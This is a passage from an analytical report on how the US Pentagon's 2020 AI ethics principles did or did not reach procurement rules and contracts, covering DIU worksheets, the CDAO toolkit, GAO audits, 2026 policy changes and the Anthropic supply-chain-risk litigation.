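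- **What could those harms be, and how can the team avoid them?** DIU calls this "harms modeling", and expects the team to do it before building the system and again after deployment.
- **What would flawed data do?** A team with mostly desert images would have to consider what happens in snow.
- **How will someone audit the system?** This needs a plan during development, since the team may not be able to reconstruct missing records later.
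- **Does new data make the system worse?** After deployment, the team has to confirm that it does not, and to carry out further harm assessments and quality checks.

A DIU spokesperson called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action". That is true compared with the principles, since a programme manager can at least tell whether a supplier has named a baseline. But critics noted that the guidelines do not address autonomous weapons, and Bryce Goodman, who co-wrote them, acknowledged that they offer no universally reliable way to fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm.

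DIU said it was already using the guidelines in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. Its 2021 report also included two case studies, one on a health-care project involving Google and other companies and one on foreign malign influence, according to *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, a post by the data analytics company Quantifind.

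The best evidence of what happened next comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) itself. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that 11 suppliers with active prototypes piloted the guidelines that year. Some of the companies could not tell whether the guidelines were law and consulted their lawyers. DIU answered that they are recommendations, although a company "may be contractually obligated" to comply with them. Companies usually show compliance by submitting a completed worksheet that DIU accepts.

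The guidelines did become binding for some suppliers, but they mainly required suppliers to answer the questions. DIU wrote that a successful process means only that people have raised and documented the issues, not that anyone has resolved them. A classifier with a serious defect could pass all three stages if the supplier disclosed it. There is a sensible reason for this, since companies hide defects if disclosure brings a penalty, but it leaves the decision about the defect to someone else.

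The review names no prototype that DIU cancelled, redesigned or restricted because of a worksheet. The closest it comes to recording a change is the case of a supplier that did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because it feared revealing details of its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it needed only a description of the measures the company used in training and deployment, not source code. This resolved the company's concerns. The case is modest evidence of an effect, since DIU obtained information about bias that the supplier had been reluctant to share.

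### Sixty-four tasks and a voluntary toolkit

DIU wrote its guidelines for its own programmes. Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the plan for the rest of the department, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", or tasks.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 64 the department completed. CDAO did finish the one it called the cornerstone of the plan, an online toolkit, which it announced on 14 November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). The toolkit draws on DIU's worksheets and on civilian standards, and CDAO described the first version as a "Minimum Viable Product", with just enough features to be usable. CDAO also published guidance on testing AI in 2024.

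Its section on acquisition covers most of what a buyer of the drone classifier would need. In CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, officials find questions about whether:

- their requirements follow the principles on matters such as documentation, usage rights and access for auditing the model;
- they and the supplier have agreed who is responsible if a purchased system goes wrong in use;
- both sides have budgeted for model cards, continuous monitoring, retraining, user training, audits and the system's eventual retirement;
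- there are plans to record where the data came from, who labelled it and how anyone changed it.

The budget item is probably the most useful, because it would force a discussion of money before anyone signed. However, Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon's CDAO Issues Toolkit on Responsible AI Best Practices* noted, from the Pentagon's press release, that the toolkit is voluntary. An official who answers "no" to every question can therefore still award the contract.

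CDAO appears to have wanted something firmer. Its February 2024 slides, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, link the toolkit to Directive 3000.09, which requires sponsors of certain autonomous weapons to show senior reviewers that the weapons are consistent with the principles. CDAO hoped to use the directive as a "pathfinder" for similar requirements in other policies. This implies that most other policies still lacked such a requirement four years after the principles came out.

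Standard contract wording was also unfinished when the main toolkit came out, almost four years after officials had promised new contracting language. CDAO's team told MeriTalk that it planned to add an acquisition toolkit "with standardized contract language" in the near future.

### No standard clause and no department-wide guidance

The Pentagon could have brought the principles into contracts most directly through a clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, its additions to the government-wide procurement rules. After Hicks's 2021 memo, the law firm Perkins Coie advised AI companies to expect agencies to include the principles in contract requirements and use them when choosing between bidders.

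No such clause appears to have entered the regulation between 2020 and 2025. The government normally has to publish a significant new rule and invite comments, and the contractors that would have to comply have every reason to notice it. The apparent absence of a clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon did not make the principles a standard contract term. It is weaker evidence about individual contracts, especially other transaction agreements, whose terms officials rarely publish.

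In June 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not issued general department-wide guidance on acquiring AI either. It intended to write some but had no concrete plan or timeline. The army, navy and air force had none of their own, and military officials told the auditors that such guidance would help. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023), one cause of the delay was the creation of the CDAO, which had paused the work until the new office had a clearer plan.

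The auditors had looked at the informal material, which included the Air Force's guidebook, DIU's worksheets and a CDAO user guide for AI projects. They concluded that these documents "do not constitute guidance that establishes component-wide policy" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Watchdog Says*, 2023). "Component" is the Pentagon's word for a service, agency or command.

GAO asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, grouped their answers into 31 factors, and compared these with the Pentagon's practice. The factors were commercial, such as understanding the need, making a business case and negotiating data rights, so this was not an audit of ethics. But the finding is arguably worse for the principles than an ethics audit would have been, because if buyers had no common guidance on securing rights to training data, they had none on the contract terms that traceability depends on.

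GAO made four recommendations, one to the Secretary of Defense and one to each of the three military departments, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. CDAO planned to publish an instruction on acquiring AI by September 2024. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of CDAO's AI strategy, the Air Force expected to finish by January 2026, and the Army gave no date. GAO still listed all four as open in April 2026, though its progress notes were from about 2023 and 2024 and may not cover later work. But in November 2025, two researchers, Lugo and Davis, listed the documents that govern Pentagon software purchases, and their list includes no instruction on acquiring AI.

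The department did better on another GAO recommendation, that future AI strategies include all the elements of a comprehensive strategy. GAO closed it as implemented after CDAO published a new strategy in November 2023. A strategy is easier to produce because it does not oblige a programme office to change a solicitation or pay for anything.

### An invented programme in the Software Acquisition Pathway

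GAO found no single Pentagon guide to buying AI, but a careful programme manager might still find everything necessary in the department's many other documents. Lugo and Davis (2026) tested this in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* by taking a hypothetical programme through the paperwork.

Lugo and Davis studied only the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. In this phase, the programme office writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, and written policy first has to turn into decisions about a particular system. Developers then build and release the software in short cycles during the execution phase.

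Their invented programme, "Targeting AI", combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front line with unreliable communications. They modelled it on public descriptions of real efforts, including Project Maven. For comparison, they followed the same steps for an ordinary program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. If the documents were equally vague about both, the problem would be the pathway in general, not its treatment of AI.

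From ten candidates, they then selected and examined five situations that the programme office would have to plan for. For each one, they identified the documents the office must produce, collected the applicable policies and rated the support those policies gave. "Explicit" meant a direct mandate, an assigned role, a decision trigger or a specific content requirement. "Partial" meant that a relevant document existed but was too general for an office to apply the same way each time. "Absent" meant no meaningful guidance.

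One situation received "explicit", four received "partial" and none received "absent".

| Situation | Rating | What the documents supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | Early planning for data rights, and protection against theft | Where data comes from, how good the labels are, what retraining will need |
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, with CDAO guidance specific to AI | Core test rules do not fully include that guidance |
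| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security planning and supply chain checks | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Support after fielding | Partial | Terms for monitoring and updates | How much decline should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | The 2020 principles, Hicks's memo and the 2022 strategy | Any required document or review that checks for it |

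The rows on traceability and human oversight are the most directly relevant to the principles. In 2020 the Department of Defense promised auditable methods and data sources. Five years later, according to Lugo and Davis, the core documents did not clearly require an office to record which data and model version went into a release. If the targeting software recommended the wrong building, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a bug, poisoned training data or a compromised component from a supplier.

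They found plenty of policy on human oversight but no fixed point at which anyone had to apply it. The instruction that governs the pathway has no mechanism for verifying, before development begins in earnest, that an operator can override the system. An office could follow that instruction completely and never write down how a person would switch the system off, which is what the "governable" principle is about.

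The flight planner had few of these problems. Its data came from established official sources, its results were reproducible, and ordinary version control was enough to trace a release. This supports the conclusion that the gaps are specific to AI, although Lugo and Davis did not formally rate the flight planner.

Lugo and Davis acknowledge most of the study's limits. The author with experience of defence acquisition assigned all the ratings alone, so there is no measure of whether a second expert would agree. The programme is fictional. The results apply best to custom software on military systems and have little bearing on the contracts that the Pentagon signed with leading AI companies in July 2025. The most important limit is that Lugo and Davis read policies, not contracts. They showed that an office could follow the core rules and omit traceability, but they had no evidence on how many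 do.

The count also depends on how they set up the exercise. Each situation combines several needs in one rating, which pulls the results towards "partial". Under support after fielding, for example, they considered the guidance on monitoring explicit, but found no standard for detecting that a model's performance had drifted. The only "explicit" rating, for testing, is generous because it relies on supplementary CDAO guidance that an office may not know about. If only the core instructions had counted, testing would probably have been "partial" too.

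They propose putting the requirements into documents that programme offices already have to write. The additions would include an annex on training data, stated triggers for retraining and withdrawal, and mandatory content on human oversight, none of which needs a new ethical principle.

### Can informal guidance do the work of a clause?

People who worked on the guidelines could reply that this is too legalistic. A programme manager doesn't need a regulation to ask a supplier about bias, and a good question at the planning stage may have more effect than a clause nobody reads. A standard clause might even be counterproductive, because AI purchases range from maintenance forecasts to targeting, and a text that fitted all of them would probably be vague enough for suppliers to answer with boilerplate. Informal guidance can also change quickly and spread without orders. Goodman said DIU had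 given its guidelines to several civilian agencies, including the Department of Transportation, and the unit's spokesperson hoped the thinking would "trickle down" to private companies.

DIU's experience gives this reply some support. Its staff talked with a reluctant supplier and reassured it, and the supplier then explained its bias checks. They also reported that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and recommended that officials favour such companies when choosing between bidders. If the pattern is real, buyers have a self-interested reason to ask about the principles. However, DIU had only 11 suppliers in the group and published no figures. Well-run companies probably do most things better, including filling in worksheets, so the correlation doesn't show that the guidelines improved any product.

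The same review shows how much the informal approach depended on people with unusual expertise. Each project had a programme manager, a technical expert and a dedicated support team of technical and ethics specialists, and Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) staff considered this expertise integral to the results. They estimated that a supplier needed about two to six hours for each worksheet, which is little time for a prototype contract, but several suppliers first sent answers too short to show whether the programme complied. DIU staff noticed and asked again, whereas an office without such specialists might have accepted the worksheets as they were.

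Lugo and Davis make a similar point about models that lose accuracy over time. A programme office can require monitoring, retraining and a way to return to an earlier version, but if the standard guidance does not mention them, "the government must already know to ask for them". Offices that already know the most about AI are the most likely to ask, which would fit the uneven results of GAO's 2026 audit.

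Guidance seems to have been weakest after deployment, when the supplier has been paid and the experts have moved on. DIU found that the Pentagon often lacked the people or tools to monitor a supplier's system and relied on the supplier to monitor itself. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the Pentagon had yet audited a deployed AI system. When DIU asked suppliers that reached this stage how they maintained and updated their models, most hesitated or delayed "unless this is specifically required". DIU recommended putting the responsible AI work, with its costs and deadlines, into the statement of work before a project starts.

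## What did the US policy change of 2026 do to the principles?

At the end of 2025 the five principles adopted in 2020 were still official policy, but they took effect mostly through guidance that programme offices could ignore. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth changed the policy around them without repealing them. He redefined "responsible AI", ordered contract terms on subjects other than the principles, and set up a board that can waive most of the department's internal rules. A presidential memorandum in June then required national security agencies to use AI that is reliable and controllable, but it did not mention the principles either.

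### The memo of 9 January

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth to its senior leaders. He told them to build an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects to set the pace. One is for finding new ways of fighting with AI, and another gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. "Responsible AI" appears in a single paragraph near the end, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

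Deputy Secretary Hicks had used "responsible AI" for the policies and offices that put the principles into effect. Hegseth used it mainly for two properties of a product. A model must have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In a speech three days later, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, 2026). A model could meet that definition without auditable training data or an off switch.

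Three orders followed from the new meaning:

- By 9 April, 90 days after the memo, the CDAO had to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for choosing products. Hegseth did not define objectivity.
- By 8 July, after 180 days, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
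- The CDAO had to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This order had no deadline.

AI companies usually publish policies that forbid some uses of their products, and the any-lawful-use clause would stop those policies from limiting the Pentagon. The clause doesn't cancel the Pentagon's own principles, which officials could still apply internally. But the principles are not law, so a use can breach them and still be lawful. Suppose the Army bought its drone classifier under such a clause and later sent the labels straight to strike planners without new tests. That would conflict with the "reliable" principle, but the supplier would have no contractual ground to object.

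The wording of the standard contract term was not public in February 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts, and there seems to be no public report that the under secretary had issued it by July. The order may still have had an effect, because officials can negotiate the same term contract by contract, as they tried to do with Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA), by contrast, pulled back on civilian purchases. Its first draft of an AI clause gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", but it retreated from this in a second draft in June, after public comments, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

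### The Barrier Removal Board and the argument over speed

Hegseth also told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". He listed data sharing, permission to run on networks, testing and certification, contracting and hiring among the barriers to AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers".

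The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, but that limit protects very little of the responsible AI policy. The principles, Hicks's memo, the CDAO's test guidance and Directive 3000.09 all rest on the department's own authority, so the board could in theory waive any of them. It could not waive an act of Congress or the law of war. If only a departmental instruction required the drone classifier's programme office to test separately in desert, forest and snow, the office could now ask the board to lift that requirement.

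The administration justifies this by pointing to the danger of delay. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". If a review takes a year and a better model comes out every few months, soldiers always have an old one, and they may face an enemy who does not wait for reviews. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the board, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

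Speed could also make systems safer. Hegseth wants small teams to give AI to operators, collect feedback within days and issue corrections quickly. Analysts who use a classifier every day may find faults that a long review on paper would miss. And if AI spares civilians by making attacks more precise, as the White House argues, an ethics review ought to count the civilians harmed by delay.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy memo, argues that the memo wrongly treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. It also objects that the waiver power turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception", and that the any-lawful-use clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. The government then needs its own experts, and DIU's experience with its worksheets suggests that most buying offices have too few.

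Learning from use also works only if users can see the mistakes. An analyst will notice when the classifier labels a tree as a tank, but not when it misses a tank and never puts it in the queue. If the labels go to strike planners, they may learn of an error after a strike has killed a civilian. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) raised the concern that commanders would interpret "meaningful human control" in different ways, or ignore it. The US standard, in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is vaguer, so the concern applies to it at least as well. In February, according to MeriTalk's *AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), military officials said that they were struggling to balance speed and safety.

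Each side is right about some requirements. If the Army has to repeat a network approval that another office has completed, a waiver saves months and loses little. Waiving the snow tests would also save time, but it would leave a dangerous fault undiscovered. The board is supposed to tell such cases apart, but its design gives it little reason to be strict. The under secretary who runs it also receives monthly reports on how fast the seven projects are moving, and Hegseth did not reserve a seat for anyone whose job is to defend the requirements. Hegseth also did not tell the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which rules it has lifted.

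### The presidential memorandum of June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The memorandum mainly promotes faster adoption, but it requires all the AI these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the 2020 "governable" principle. It also calls for rigorous testing, makes commanders and agency heads accountable, and bans the use of AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

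These limits are real, but some add more than others. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. The requirements for reliability and control add more, because they come from the president, and a board that Hegseth created presumably cannot waive them. However, the same document rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, which had set the previous rules for AI in national security, so it replaced one set of limits with another.

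The memorandum's penalties apply only to suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company may be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year to keep such a supplier, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Officials who field an unreliable system face no comparable penalty or reporting rule, so F in the compliance condition is large for suppliers but undefined for the Pentagon.

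Nguyen and Horowitz (2026), in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both read the memo fairly favourably. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but he warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" and wants Congress to write the main elements into law. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, sees "more continuity than change" from the Biden memo and doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the new one. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, concluding in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

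The memorandum's effect depends largely on how the Pentagon follows it up. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the directive by early December.

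### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The principles are probably still formally in force. Neither Hegseth in January nor Trump in June named or rescinded them. Directive 3000.09, which applies the principles to certain autonomous weapons, apparently remains in effect until the update comes out. In GAO's October 2026 audit, officials still treated responsible AI as existing guidance. The Department of the Air Force kept Hicks's policy on its website in 2026, but this is weak evidence because web pages often outlast the policies they describe.

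Congress has also given ethics a firmer legal basis than the principles ever had. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a team from across the Pentagon to develop frameworks for, among other things, compliance with ethical principles when the department develops and buys AI models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement. But the frameworks could be loose, and the lawyers at Inside Government Contracts expected the department to favour speed and fewer constraints when writing them.

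In practice, the leadership has stopped using the principles as its standard. The table compares them with the two documents of 2026.

| 2020 principle | Hegseth's memo, January | Trump's memorandum, June |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | One accountable leader for each of the seven projects | Commanders and agency heads are accountable at every level |
| Equitable | No ideological "tuning"; nothing on other kinds of bias | No "ideological bias" |
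| Traceable | Documented interfaces, so that other suppliers can connect their products | No express duty to keep auditable records |
| Reliable | Testing and certification appear among the possible "blockers" | Systems must be reliable and robust, with rigorous testing |
| Governable | Nothing | Staff must be able to monitor and correct a system |

The policy change weakened traceability most. Neither document closes the gap in release records that Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's software rules. The meaning of bias also narrowed, from any unintended skew to political slant. If a classifier mistakes farm trucks for military ones in snow, the error would no longer count as bias because it isn't political. The classifier might still fail the June memorandum's separate robustness requirement, which covers performance "under a variety of circumstances".

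The main offices behind the principles remained, but their work changed. Hegseth kept the CDAO, which owns the responsible AI toolkit, but told it to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and to rank AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their mission. He did not mention the CDAO's responsible AI staff or assign anyone to maintain the toolkit. A companion memo raised the status of the Defense Innovation Unit, whose staff wrote the worksheets for suppliers, and tasked it with leading the adoption of commercial products. Staff in both offices could still ask suppliers about harms and data sources, but they would get no credit for it under the measures in the January memo.

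### How a different set of principles reached the contract templates

While the 2020 principles lost influence, two newer ones went from an executive order to Pentagon contract wording in about 15 months. Trump signed the order, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It established two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

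The White House budget office then turned the principles into purchasing rules. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to include contract terms on the principles in every new LLM solicitation or order from 11 December 2025, and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. Each solicitation must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, help for users, a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles, and summary cards that describe the model, system or data. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers. It should also make the main requirements "material" to payment, so that it can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a breach.

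The Pentagon's templates followed on 20 October 2026. John Tenaglia, who heads its pricing and contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory but that they could adapt the wording. As Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports, there are three templates:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses how much information to demand from suppliers;
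- standard text for the solicitation, which tells bidders what documents to send to show that they comply;
- contract language for the statement of work, the part that sets out what the supplier must do.

This is what Pentagon officials promised for the 2020 principles at their launch, and what the CDAO was still planning in late 2023.

| | 2020 principles | Unbiased AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
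| Origin | Memo from the Secretary of Defense | Executive order from the president |
| Coverage | All AI that the Pentagon develops or uses | LLMs that federal agencies buy, except in national security systems |
| Who turned them into purchasing rules | Nobody for the whole department; the CDAO and DIU wrote guidance | The White House budget office |
| Deadline for contract terms | None | New solicitations from 11 December 2025 |
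| If a supplier refuses to comply | Depends on the individual contract | The agency should be able to end the contract |
| Standard Pentagon wording | Apparently none by the end of 2025 | October 2026 |

A presidential order probably made the largest difference, because it brought in an office outside the Pentagon with authority over purchasing. Other departments acted on the same instructions, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), for example, gave its contracting officers guidance in May. In 2020 Secretary Esper had authority only over his own department, and no outside office told him what a contract had to contain. But the order would have been hard to apply by itself, because a contracting officer can check whether the supplier has sent a model card but cannot easily check whether the model is "truth-seeking".

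The deadline explains less. The Pentagon's templates came seven months after agencies were due to update their policies. Hicks and the CDAO had also set deadlines for work on the older principles, but no standard clause resulted. A deadline seems to matter mainly when the task is specific and somebody outside the department is waiting for the result.

Narrower content helped the Unbiased AI Principles. They apply to one type of product, whose makers already tend to publish usage policies and model cards, so the paperwork adds little work, whereas the 2020 principles cover every kind of military AI. But the newer principles are no more precise. EPIC (2026) and three other groups called them "ill-defined" when asking GSA to remove them from its draft terms. The budget office dealt with the vagueness by asking for documents, and the Pentagon could have done the same for traceability in 2020.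 Tenaglia's adaptable templates also weaken the argument that AI purchases vary too much for standard wording.

Two cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as Hegseth wanted objective models anyway, while the Pentagon's leadership changed several times after it adopted the 2020 principles. They do show that the Pentagon can turn an abstract principle into contract language fairly quickly when its leaders and the White House both want it to.

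The October templates can require model and data cards, which would help with traceability, one of the older principles. They would help least with the riskiest systems, because the budget office only encourages agencies to apply its rules to national security systems, a category that includes weapons, command and intelligence systems. The rules also cover only LLMs, which excludes a drone classifier. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

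A template also does not show that purchasing changed, because an office can choose the lightest requirements and a supplier can send documents it had already published for other customers. Better evidence would be a bidder that lost because it could not describe its training data, or a supplier that changed its model to keep a contract.

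## Do the limits in AI companies' Pentagon contracts give the principles force?

On the evidence to December 2026, the limits give the principles very little force. AI companies set their own limits on military use, and some of these resemble the 2020 principles. A company that won't supply a model for autonomous weapons because the model makes too many mistakes is applying much the same standard as the "reliable" principle. If the company gets that limit into a contract, it could in theory hold the Pentagon to it even after the department's leaders have lost interest in the principles. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in 2026, and the Pentagon excluded its products. OpenAI signed terms that mostly refer to existing law and policy, which the Pentagon interprets.

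### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to prototype AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a closer relationship than a sale of software, in which the companies agreed to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on their models and join them in simulated crises.

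Two of the tasks concern responsible AI in its older sense. All four companies were to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of future models. Google was also to lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

These tasks could teach officials something, but they require less of companies than the JAIC's 2021 data-labelling contracts, which obliged each contractor to show how its own product addressed the principles. A company could give a good seminar and still supply a model with no record of its training data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that they have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts. Developers know the most about their next models, so the Pentagon has reason to ask them, provided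 somebody else checks the answers.

The Intercept does not report any clause that requires a company to follow the five principles. This is only weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the government blacked out so much of the agreements, including the descriptions of work it added later. But these are among the Pentagon's most prominent AI deals, and there is no public sign that they made the principles a contractual duty.

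### Anthropic's two limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

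In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", a term that Secretary Hegseth made general policy in January. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address".

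The limit on weapons is close to the "reliable" principle, which requires a system to have defined uses and to be tested within them. The limit on surveillance has no real counterpart among the five principles. Even if Anthropic had won completely, its limits would therefore have supported only part of the 2020 list, leaving out bias and auditable records.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that, in a negotiating session in December, the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic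 executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

The point about exceptions is strong, because a commander under fire cannot wait for a supplier's approval, even if the supplier would always give it.

The talks then collapsed within a week:

- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.
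- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
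- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

### Two courts and two laws

District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws.

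| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
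| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No: the law is aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic was open about its terms | Yes: the law does not require a bad motive |
| Free speech (First Amendment) | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
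| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the other designation survives, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems.

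On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

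The judges disagreed partly about how much control Anthropic has. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, that it cannot alter Claude or shut it down once it is on the department's systems, and that the limits were "purely contractual". The D.C. Circuit put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. In the one such incident that Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic cannot monitor or change a deployed model but does decide how the next version, which the Pentagon will want, will behave.

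For suppliers in general, the appeals ruling matters more. The majority held that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. If the ruling survives, a company that openly enforces a safety limit risks exclusion as well as the loss of one contract.

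Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would still not have to accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A supplier's limits therefore last only as long as the Pentagon wants the product enough to accept them.

The dispute still provides evidence of commitment, mostly Anthropic's. The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A company that did not mean its limits would have signed, so Anthropic's refusal is credible evidence that it meant them.

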